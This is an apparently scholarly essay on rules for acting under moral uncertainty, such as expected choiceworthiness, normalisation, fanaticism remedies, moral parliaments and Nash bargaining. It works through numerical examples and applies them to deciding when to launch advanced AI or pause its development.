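Each timing model assumes a single moral view, so a planner who gives credence to several views gets several launch dates. The best-known way to combine them treats moral theories much like possible facts. The planner estimates how strongly each theory recommends an option, which philosophers call the option's choiceworthiness, and weights it by their credence in the theory. If c₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

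EC(A) = c₁ · CW₁(A) + c₂ · CW₂(A) + … + cₙ · CWₙ(A)

The planner should choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this in *Moral Uncertainty* as the default rule whenever the theories' scores are comparable. Catholic theologians had already argued for centuries about what to do when the Church Fathers disagreed, and the modern discussion of moral uncertainty seems to have begun with a 1977 article by the philosopher Ted Lockhart.

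### The analogy with factual uncertainty

MacAskill and colleagues think that planners should handle moral uncertainty the way they usually handle factual uncertainty, by averaging over the possibilities. The objection that a moral theory is either true or false, rather than a matter of chance, applies equally to mathematical claims. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is already fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for the bet.

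Their other main case is a woman who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about a fact, such as what chickens can experience, or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she would have a strong reason to identify hers before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

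In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) also argue against two simpler rules, one of which is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Suppose someone can kill one person to save ten, and has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids the killing. Under this rule, she should kill. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each of them 30%, the theory that forbids the killing has the highest credence, so under the rule she should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism still recommend it.

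The other simple rule is to choose whichever option is most likely to be right. It doesn't depend on how theories are counted, but it doesn't account for how wrong an option might be. An option might have a 51% chance of being right and a 49% chance of being terribly wrong, while the alternative would at worst be slightly wrong.

Expected choiceworthiness can also favour an option that no theory ranks first. Suppose we have equal credence in two theories, and each assigns 0 to its own top option, −10 to the other's top option and −1 to a compromise. Each top option averages −5 and the compromise averages −1, so the compromise is best. A robust AI transition plan could be best in the same way.

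The analogy is convincing, but it depends on the scores being comparable, and a longtermist's score and a libertarian's have no common unit.

### Putting theories on one scale

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple AI agents to act on several ethical theories at once. They point out that a theory would gain undue weight if someone measured it in "micro-utils" and the others in "utils".

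Suppose a woman with a free Saturday can visit her grandmother, work at a food bank, pick up litter or stay at home. She has 60% credence in a partialist view on which her grandmother's good counts ten times as much as a stranger's, and 40% in an impartial view. Here are the four options' scores on each view, in that view's own units.

| Option | Partialist view (60%) | Impartial view (40%) |
|---|---|---|
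| Visit her grandmother | 10 | 100 |
| Food bank | 5 | 500 |
| Pick up litter | 4 | 400 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If she applies the rule directly to these numbers, the food bank scores 203 and the visit scores 46. But the food bank scores higher only because the impartial view's units are so small.

One solution is to find something on which the two views agree and use it to set a common scale. Both views give strangers the same weight, so the gap between the food bank and staying at home should be the same size on both. She therefore multiplies the impartial scores by k:

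k = (gap on the partialist view) / (gap on the impartial view) = 5/500 = 0.01

The visit then gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the food bank gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, so she should visit her grandmother.

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes a similar comparison between person-affecting views and views that also count future people. Both assign the same value to making a living person better off, so that value can set a common scale for comparing them.

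Views with nothing in common need a different method. Range normalisation gives each view's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0:

CW′(A) = (CW(A) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The visit has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the food bank has 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, so she should go to the food bank.

Variance normalisation uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average:

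CW′(A) = (CW(A) − average score) / standard deviation

The visit gets 0.6 × 1.47 + 0.4 × (−0.73) = 0.59 and the food bank gets 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 1.21 = 0.53, so she should visit her grandmother after all.

Some theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there seems to be no answer to how much worse. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule from voting theory, with the theories as voters whose votes carry weight in proportion to credence. An option's score on each theory is the number of options that it beats:

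B(A) = c₁ · (options ranked below A on theory 1) + c₂ · (options ranked below A on theory 2) + …

The visit's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and the food bank's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, so she should go to the food bank.

The four methods split evenly, even though her credences and moral judgements stay the same. The results can also depend on options she would never choose. If litter-picking is no longer an option, the Borda rule switches to the visit, by 1.6 to 1.4, and variance normalisation switches very narrowly to the food bank. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda rule is sensitive to how people divide up the options.

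A planner could avoid this by normalising over every possible option instead of only the available ones, but Greaves and Ord point out that the set of all possible options is hard to define. Range normalisation also fails if a theory has no highest or lowest score. Ecoffet and Lehman use an intermediate method, which averages each theory's variance over the situations the agent might encounter. A theory then has more influence on decisions that are unusually important by its own standards.

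Normalising within a single decision removes sensitivity to the stakes. If a planner has only two options, range and variance normalisation both favour the option with more credence behind it. MacAskill and Ord rejected this rule because it ignores the stakes.

Some philosophers think moral theories measure value on an absolute scale, so two theories could agree about every comparison and still differ about how much everything matters. Others think each planner has to choose an exchange rate between theories, and that many different rates are rational. Planners can calculate expected choiceworthiness under either view, but neither view includes a way to settle disputes about the rate. When theories share some content, as longtermist and person-affecting views do, that content seems the best basis for a common scale.

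### Why views that value extra lives dominate

Greaves and Ord apply the rule to a planner who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, while on the average view it is the average.

Suppose ten people have an average well-being of 50, and an eleventh person comes into existence with a well-being of 30. On the total view, this is an improvement of 30, while the average falls by about 1.8. If eight billion people already exist, the total also rises by 30, but the average falls by only a few billionths. On most person-affecting views, the addition makes no difference. At any exchange rate between the views that doesn't change with the size of the population, adding the person will come out better once enough people exist.

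Extinction risk produces a similar result. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people living in each century, for a total of 70 trillion future people. Everyone alive now could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and the reduction in risk saves 700 million future lives on average. The net benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as the net cost on a person-affecting view. If the two views share a common scale, the planner should make the sacrifice whenever their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting one.

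Settling space makes the difference much larger. Greaves and Ord suppose that people today could give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to start settlements on 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years. Even if each planet had only a tenth of Earth's population and life there were half as good, a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view would be enough for it to prevail.

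This happens because the stakes on a person-affecting view are limited to what people alive now can lose, whereas on the total view they increase with every possible future person.

A view can escape this domination if the strength of its opposition also grows with the population. Greaves and Ord doubt that many serious views meet this condition, but they discuss critical-level views, which can. On these views, adding a person is good only if their well-being is above a certain level. If a planner has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view, the rule combines them into a single view with a critical level one fifth as high. This hardly matters if future lives will be very good, but if they will be mediocre and the critical level is high, the planner should avoid a large population.

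The total view might also not dominate the asymmetric view, on which only miserable future lives count. If a fixed share of future people were miserable, the asymmetric view's case against a large future would grow with population as quickly as the total view's case for one. A planner who gave some credence to both views would then have to estimate how many future people would be miserable.

The rule also implies something close to the repugnant conclusion. Even planners who think that conclusion is almost certainly false will act on it, or on a version with a somewhat higher minimum quality of life, if the population with barely worthwhile lives is large enough. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the rule.

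The choice of population view may matter less than it seems. Budolfson and Spears review the literature on public policy and find that different population views agree more in their implications than people generally recognise. A policy that makes people healthier and extinction less likely would do well on nearly all of them. Whether to delay superintelligence is a harder question, because a delay can mean both more deaths now and a safer future.

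### A planner with a small credence in longtermism

Suppose a planner has 95% credence in a person-affecting view and 5% in longtermism, and gives a death today the same weight as the absence of a future person. On Huemer's estimate of the future population, waiting in the ten-year example saves about 40,000 future lives for each extra death among people now alive. The planner should wait, and would reach the same answer with a credence in longtermism of just one in 40,000.

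In decisions about extinction, this planner should therefore act almost exactly like a committed longtermist. Whether to support a halt then depends on questions longtermists disagree about, such as whether a halt would become permanent and whether AI successors could carry on what matters. The planner would be choosing a policy for eight billion people by settling disputes within a view that the planner considers 95% likely to be false.

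With range normalisation, the same planner should launch, because there are only two options and 95% of the credence favours launching. Raising the credence in longtermism from 5% to 45% wouldn't change the answer under either method, so for this planner the choice of scale matters more than how plausible longtermism is.

### Fanaticism and its remedies

Fanaticism occurs when a view with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes on that view are enormous. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, an introduction to decision rules, gives the example of a view on which cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. Anyone who follows expected choiceworthiness and gives this view even a minuscule credence could end up sparing a forest even though a hungry village needs the land.

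It is often sensible to act on an unlikely possibility. Greaves and Ord observe that people lock their bikes even though a thief would probably not come that day. But an unlikely moral view doesn't always outweigh the others just because its stakes are high. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Even if nobody thinks that giving is wrong, MacAskill and colleagues argue that finding Singer's view slightly plausible isn't always enough to require giving, because people also have reasons to spend money on themselves and their friends. They estimate that saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200. They think a person should pay that much to spare a child a one-in-ten chance of drowning, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So someone with 10% credence in Singer's view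 should give the money, but someone with less than 1% perhaps needn't.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines fanaticism mathematically. Its example is a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory on which abandoning a person in plain danger is a grave wrong, so going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right.

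Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options you start with, you can always add new theories that determine the ranking and have no more than that much credence in total. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low.

Normalisation is one remedy. With range normalisation, the robot gives the left room 0.99 and the right room 0.01, so it goes left. But this discards real differences in what the theories claim. Someone who thinks the whole future of humanity depends on a decision gets no more influence than someone who thinks it hardly matters. Szabo and colleagues object that extreme stakes are part of what some theories hold, so a planner can't just normalise them away.

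Another remedy is to limit how much value any view can place on the future. Suppose the planner decides that the entire future is worth at most ten times as much as the lives of everyone alive today. In the extinction example, a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk would then be worth at most 700,000 lives, so sacrificing seven million would no longer be worthwhile. With a limit of a thousand times, the sacrifice would be worthwhile again, so the verdict depends on where the planner sets the limit. A limit also has disturbing implications. Close to it, doubling the number of happy people adds almost no value, and if bad lives have a similar limit, doubling the number of tortured people makes things hardly any worse. A total utilitarian would reject both claims, so a planner who imposes a limit on the total view is weighing a different theory.

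Planners could instead ignore any theory whose credence falls below some cut-off, such as 1%. The result would then depend on how they divide up theories. Someone with 3% credence in longtermism might split it between four versions, each with 0.75%, and so ignore longtermism altogether.

Szabo and colleagues propose a more careful method that trims the most extreme scores for each option, up to a chosen share of credence, before averaging. With 10% trimming, the robot ignores the duty-based theory and goes left. Trimming prevents theories from dominating only if their combined credence is no more than the chosen share. The duty-based theory would have no influence if the robot had 9% credence in it, but would decide the matter at 11%.

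Szabo and colleagues also consider choosing the option with the highest median score, which is never fanatical. But if one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, whatever the stakes. Under this rule, a planner with 51% credence in a person-affecting view should launch, even if the launch would be a catastrophe on every other view. They admit that this may be a serious drawback, and suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise.

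Planners who believe in an absolute scale of value must also consider versions of each theory on which everything matters a million times more than usual. Greaves and Ord suggest giving these "hysterical" versions very low credence. That is reasonable, but the credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise. A one-in-a-thousand credence in the million-fold version of a theory still contributes a thousand times as much to expected choiceworthiness as full credence in the ordinary version. Moral parliaments instead address fanaticism by limiting each view's power to its share of the seats.

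### Absolute rights

Rights that nobody may violate, whatever the benefits, are especially hard to score. If violating them scores minus infinity, every plan can end up with the same expected score of minus infinity. The planner's degree of credence in the right also becomes irrelevant, because any nonzero probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity.

A finite score lets the planner compare the options but misrepresents an absolute right not to be killed. If killing an innocent person scores −1,000 and letting someone die scores −1, the planner should kill one person to save 1,001, which someone who believes in the right would deny. A larger penalty, such as −1,000,000, would represent this belief more accurately but make the rule more fanatical, because the theory would dominate decisions at a much lower credence.

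Finite scores also let us compare a certain wrong with a risk of a worse one. If the wrongs in Kant's ranking had finite scores, a lie would be exactly as bad as some gamble between failing to help and committing murder. MacAskill and colleagues think that no such gamble is equally bad under Kant's theory, which is one reason they treat the theory as only a ranking.

With the Borda rule, a libertarian can rank plans that respect rights above those that don't, without giving any plan an infinite score. MacAskill and colleagues suggest it may be an advantage that planners can use the rule for all their theories at once, including those with more detailed scores. But planners then have to discard the detail. A longtermist's ranking would be the same whether two plans differed by a trillion lives or by one, and a libertarian's would be the same whether the second-ranked plan was forbidden or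 just less preferred.

To keep the detail where possible, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a planner first use expected choiceworthiness to merge the theories that share a scale, then hold a vote between the merged theory and the rest. This could give a theory with little credence a large influence on the vote. Suppose a planner has 5% credence in longtermism, 55% in a person-affecting view and 40% in a libertarian view. The planner merges the first two because they share a scale, and longtermism's enormous stakes determine what the merged theory recommends. The longtermist option then gets 60% of the vote.

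### Credences that depend on the option

More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2025) have questioned whether a planner should have a single credence in each theory. In *Accounting for Context*, they place their firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, where it can save either a patient or a stock of insulin on which many lives may depend. The robot can easily predict the result of saving the patient, but the value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which it can't work out during the fire. Szabo and Modgil propose that the robot should give utilitarianism less credence when it evaluates the insulin than when it evaluates the patient.

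If the robot's credences in moral theories depend on which option it is evaluating, it can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose plan A scores 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while plan B scores 9 and 1, so both theories prefer A. If the robot's credences in the two theories are 20% and 80% when evaluating A but 80% and 20% when evaluating B, then A's expected score is 3.6 and B's is 7.4, so the robot chooses B. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think the result is necessarily a mistake, and argue that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

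When comparing AI plans, it seems better to account for unreliable forecasts in the plans' scores. Nobody knows how a thirty-year halt would affect the world's governments, so a longtermist should score it as a gamble over many possible outcomes, some of them terrible. The difficulty of predicting those outcomes is a reason to be less confident in the halt's score, but it doesn't affect whether future people count.

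## Moral parliaments, bargaining and other rules

Every version of expected choiceworthiness assumes that a planner's moral doubts should affect the decision. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject that assumption. According to Greaves's summary in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, they hold that people ought to do whatever the correct moral theory requires, "end of story". On this position, if the longtermist view is true, a planner who gives it 5% credence and launches now has done wrong, however sensible the decision procedure.

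Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that someone can hold Harman and Weatherson's position about morality and still think that people should act on the probabilities when unsure of a fact, such as whether it will rain. Greaves replies that the position gives too little guidance. A planner who doesn't know which view is correct can't carry out an instruction to follow the correct one, just as a doctor who doesn't know which drug works can't carry out an instruction to prescribe it. Harman and Weatherson could still be right about which choices are ultimately wrong, but the planner needs some way to choose while still uncertain.

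### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, which means acting on whichever moral view the planner has most credence in. It needs no common scale for comparing moral views, because the planner consults only one.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view on which pigs matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% in a view on which clams matter too, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that flatly prohibits eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong.

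Another weakness of the rule, which MacAskill and Ord pointed out, is that splitting one theory into several versions can change which theory is the favourite. To be sure of their favourite, people need a way to decide when two theories count as one. Defenders of the rule have proposed a method, but Newberry and Ord think it has problems of its own.

This matters for AI because views about value are easy to subdivide. A planner with 40% credence in longtermism, 35% in a person-affecting view and 25% in a libertarian view would follow longtermism and wait. But longtermists disagree about whether AI successors could carry on what is valuable. If the planner counts the two camps as separate views with 20% credence each, the person-affecting view becomes the favourite and the planner launches, even though the planner's beliefs haven't changed.

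Rethink Priorities adds that the planner's degree of doubt makes no difference under this rule. A planner with 36% credence in their favourite view would act exactly like one who was certain of it.

### How a moral parliament works

In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the planner's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the planner does what they decide. Bostrom was developing the idea with Toby Ord and described it as a metaphor that they didn't think was exactly correct. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoists would win most votes, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on minor matters in return for something they care about greatly. The person might live selfishly but donate part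 of their income to research on existential risk.

In Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament, delegates can trade a vote on one question for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote. Under ordinary majority voting, a group with 51 of 100 seats could ignore everyone else, so Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

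For example, 60 delegates might favor launching now and 40 might favor a halt. Each group scores its own plan 10, the other group's plan 0, and a staged plan 8. Without a deal, the 60 have a 60% chance of getting their way, for an expected score of 6, and the 40 have a 40% chance, for an expected score of 4. Both groups do better by voting for the staged plan. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's delegates to settle on the lentil curry for a similar reason. Few of them rank it first, but none strongly objects to it.

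A real lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Bostrom, and later Newberry and Ord, have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the planner then takes the option with the most votes.

The trick protects minorities less than it seems to. Suppose 90 delegates favor launching and 10 favor a halt, with the same scores as before. The 90 expect 9 from a lottery, so they won't all switch to a plan they score at 8. They might agree to a smaller deal, in which the 10 support the staged plan and some of the 90 join them, but launching keeps at least half the votes in any such deal that both groups would accept. A real lottery would then give the staged plan some chance. If the planner instead takes the leading option, the 10 have given up their votes for a halt and will almost certainly get nothing in return. The utilitarians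 in Bostrom's example get something because their parliament has many questions to settle and they can concentrate their influence on one.

Newberry and Ord also think parliaments are better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 4 on both. At any credences and any exchange rate between the views, expected choiceworthiness favours one of the extreme plans, even though each is terrible on one view. Some versions of the parliament could choose the third plan. Under proportional-chances voting, however, two equal groups that care only about their average score would reject it, because a coin toss between the extremes is worth 5 to each of them. They would have to be risk-averse to accept the compromise.

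A more serious problem is that the parliament's preferences can form a cycle. A parliament might have equal numbers of three kinds of delegate. Longtermists rank a halt first, diffusion second and a race third. Libertarians, who mind government coercion most, rank diffusion first, a race second and a halt third. Nationalists rank a race first, a halt second and diffusion third. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer a halt to diffusion, two-thirds prefer diffusion to a race, and two-thirds prefer a race to a halt. If the planner compares the plans two at a time and drops the loser each time, the order of the comparisons decides which plan wins.

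Deciding questions one at a time can also leave every view worse off than if the delegates had settled them together. But a single session on every choice the planner will ever face would be far too complicated, so Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense about how much to include. They also cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that a rule for uncertain choices must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across comparisons. Avoiding fanaticism may therefore require accepting some inconsistency.

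### Nash bargaining and what happens if talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations between people. For each plan, the planner takes its score on each view, subtracts the score of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail, and raises the result to the power of the credence in that view. The best plan is the one that makes the product of these numbers largest:

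N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^c₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^c₂ × …

Here d₁ is the score of the disagreement point on the first view, and a plan is eligible only if it scores at least as high as the disagreement point on every view. Multiplying all of one view's scores by a thousand multiplies N by the same factor for every plan, so the ranking stays the same. The planner therefore needs no exchange rate between the views' scores, and longtermists don't gain influence just by measuring plans in trillions of lives.

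With only two options and no room for compromise, the Nash formula usually leads to a lottery. Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable to abstaining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably favour abstaining, whereas under the Nash formula they would eat meat with 90% probability. Adding a compromise option can remove the need for a lottery. Suppose two views favour different options, each of which scores 1 on the view that favours it and 0 on the other, and a third option scores 0.7 on both. If failing to agree would be worth 0 to both sides, the formula selects the third option whenever the credence in each view is between 30% and 70%.

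That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose a halt scores 10 for longtermists and 0 for people with a person-affecting view, an immediate launch scores the reverse, and a short pause scores 7 for both. If the planner has equal credence in the two views, the results are as follows.

| What happens if talks fail | Result of the bargain |
|---|---|
| Each side gets its worst score | Short pause |
| A coin toss between halt and launch | Short pause |
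| Development continues and the launch goes ahead | Launch |
| A halt already in force continues | Halt |

In the last two cases, one side already has everything it wants and would lose by any deal. A planner who treats the present course of AI development as the disagreement point therefore gives supporters of speed a veto. Yet no fact settles what would happen if one person's moral views failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task is simply to choose a disagreement point that leads to satisfactory results. Rethink Priorities raises the related question of whether delegates may extort concessions from each other. If they may, a group could strengthen its position by threatening to make a failure to agree worse for everyone else.

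The formula resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but some disagreement points can bring fanaticism back. Suppose a planner has 99% credence in a view on which plan A is slightly better than plan B, and 1% credence in a view on which B is better and failed talks are no worse than A. If, on the first view, failed talks are worse than B by more than 99 times the gap between A and B, the bargain selects B outright. The first view has a weak bargaining position because failed talks would be so bad by its standards, even though the talks will never actually fail.

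Greaves also mentions that a theory on which all outcomes are equally good gains nothing from any bargain, so the formula becomes nearly useless for a planner with even slight credence that nothing matters.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the formula explains why compromise is attractive. Many donors torn between fighting poverty and helping animals would like to split their money. The formula supports splitting, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, and few of those donors would be happy with that. Similarly, it could rank a lottery between launching today and halting for thirty years as no worse than a moderate pause. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the published 2024 paper they called the comparison an open question.

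### Giving each view its own share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the donor's wish to split their giving. Each moral view gets a representative, who controls a share of the planner's resources equal to the credence in that view. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome if they make no deal and each share goes where its owner wants. Without a deal, a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens would give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Plant (2022) described an earlier version in *Wheeling and dealing*, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has divided money between "worldviews" in a similar way.

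Splitting money between the representatives fails when they work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism, which favours paying for fertility treatment so that more children are born, and anti-natalism, which favours paying for contraception so that fewer are. Splitting the money achieves nothing on either view. But both representatives see some value in bed nets against malaria, so they would agree to spend everything on those. A philanthropist who gave half her money to a campaign for an AI halt and half to one against it would have the same problem, and might do better to fund AI safety work that both sides wanted.

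The scheme also limits how much a demanding moral view can require. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view of giving might have to give away 10% of their spare money, while expected choiceworthiness can require them to give far more. That seems sensible for personal finances, but the pace of AI can't be divided among moral views the way money can.

### One world, one pace

Kaczmarek and two colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket when the planner can't divide what is at issue. Someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers would then push him with 10% probability. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if there would be a lottery, and then do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. For the pace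 of AI, this alternative seems much better than a real lottery, which would needlessly leave the fate of eight billion people to chance.

The lottery still helps to find compromises. In their *Mining Safari* case, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The planner is unsure whether all these lives count equally or a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's. Blocking one shaft saves the animals there and drowns the others. Leaving both shafts open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is better on both views than tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block. Partly blocking both shafts, which looks like the fair split, kills all the animals.

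A half-enforced halt might be like those half-blocked shafts. It could delay medical progress by a decade while the dangerous work moved to countries that ignored the halt. It would then be worse than either a full halt or no halt on both the longtermist and the person-affecting view.

If a pause works properly, though, the planner can look for a date between the extremes. In the basic timing models, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is in eight months. The best date for the long-run future is in 29 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year. If the planner has equal credence in the two views, and failed talks would leave each side no better off than the other side's best date would, the Nash bargain is a launch in about ten and a half years. Each side then gets about three-quarters of what it would gain by moving from the other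 side's best date to its own, compared with an expected half from a coin toss. With 90% credence in the person-affecting view, the launch moves up to a little over four years from now. These are new calculations from the two formulas, and they are no more reliable than their assumptions about research and death rates.

Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". On that reading, the launch dates in his timing paper are the caucus's opening demand, and it would have a strong claim to something in return if it accepted a later date.

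### Trading with bundles

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how a bargain can improve when it covers more than one question. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarians care much more about the money, and common-sense moralists care much more about the killing. If Jenny treats the choices separately, under the Nash formula she tosses a coin for each. If she combines them, she refuses to kill and gives the money to work on extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both views.

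The way decisions are grouped can change the answer, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt present this as a weakness because there is no obvious right way to group them. It is also an opportunity for someone designing an AI plan, who can't give each view its own pace of AI development but can combine the pace with other policies until the whole package is tolerable on several views.

Medical research is the clearest thing to offer people with a person-affecting view. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay for them rises from eight months to about two and a half years if medicine cuts the death rate before launch by a fifth, and to about six and a half years if it halves the rate. (These are again new calculations from his formula.) Halving the death rate would be an extraordinary achievement, and much of the research might need the AI systems that a halt would forbid, so the halt would have to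 permit narrower medical systems. The funding must also be new, because people have no reason to accept a delay in exchange for research that would happen anyway.

A sunset clause ends a halt after a fixed period unless governments renew it. It appeals to libertarians because it limits coercion, and to people with a person-affecting view because it limits deaths from delay. It could also appeal to longtermists, who fear that a halt could become a permanent ban. The lower the yearly risk of losing the future, the longer a wait is justified, so a clause that made a permanent ban much less likely could make longtermists willing to accept a longer halt, with renewals. The danger is that the halt lapses at a bad moment because a government has changed or a rival has refused to renew.

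Limits on surveillance would mainly be a concession to libertarians. A treaty could confine inspections to large data centres, forbid searches of personal computers, and compensate laboratories whose work turned out to be harmless. Longtermists would lose little from these limits as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, but they would lose more if it ever needs only a few, because inspectors could then miss it. The delegates could agree in advance whether to end the limits at that point, as longtermists would want, or to end the halt, as libertarians would. Nationalists might ask for inspections of rival countries and a guaranteed share of the eventual technology.

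Some delegates won't trade. A libertarian who believes in absolute rights won't accept a search of one innocent person in return for a shorter halt, because she doesn't think she may trade away other people's rights. She will vote for whichever plan violates no rights, and her only influence will come from her share of the seats. A bundle can win over libertarians who worry about the amount of coercion, and those who allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

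A moral parliament also assumes that delegates keep their promises, which real governments may not do. A legislature could pass the halt this year and cut the medical budget next year. The planner should therefore put all parts of a bundle into a single law or treaty and make the halt lapse if the other promises are broken. Even then, supporters of the halt might keep it in place after the reasons for it no longer applied.

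### What the planner has to supply

Rethink Priorities describes two rules that don't use credences. Under maximin, the planner chooses the plan whose lowest score on any view is highest. This is cautious, but a single far-fetched view can rule out almost any plan. Under a headcount rule, the planner chooses the plan that scores above some threshold on the most views, which is close to choosing a robust plan. As with My Favourite Theory, the headcount rule's result can change if the planner splits one view into two.

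| Rule | What the planner must supply |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Credences, and a test for when two views count as one |
| Moral parliament | Credences, how strongly each view favours each plan, a voting rule, and a list of questions to settle together |
| Nash bargaining | Credences, scores for plans and for gambles on each view, a disagreement point, and a list of questions to settle together |
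| Resource shares | Credences, scores on each view, and something to divide or a lottery in its place |
| Maximin | Scores on a common scale |
| Headcount | A threshold for each view, and a test for when two views count as one |

All of these rules require the planner to make contestable choices. The bargaining rules avoid the exchange rate that expected choiceworthiness needs, but the planner must instead choose a disagreement point and an agenda. For the pace of AI, those two choices can affect the result as much as the credences do. A careful planner would try several versions of each and trust a plan more if it kept coming out best.

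Working out a full bargain also takes effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems that must act fairly towards people with conflicting goals use simple rules for routine cases and save bargaining for cases where greater accuracy justifies the effort. According to the paper, negotiation between actual people matters most in new situations that affect many parties and need a definite agreement. A decision about the pace of AI fits that description, so a government making it could ask real longtermists, patriots, patients and libertarians to negotiate instead of guessing what their imaginary delegates would accept.

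## The rules applied to one set of numbers

A planner can compare the rules for moral uncertainty by applying them all to the same scores. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built the Moral Parliament Tool to do this. The program divides a charitable budget between projects, and its published runs show how much the result can depend on the rule. A planner can do the same for launch dates, using scores from the timing models.

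### The Moral Parliament Tool

The tool's user starts by choosing worldviews. Each worldview consists of an attitude to risk and a list of weights, mostly between 0 and 1, for things like the welfare of humans and shrimp, the interests of people alive now and people born later, and preventing harm as opposed to creating benefits. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse.

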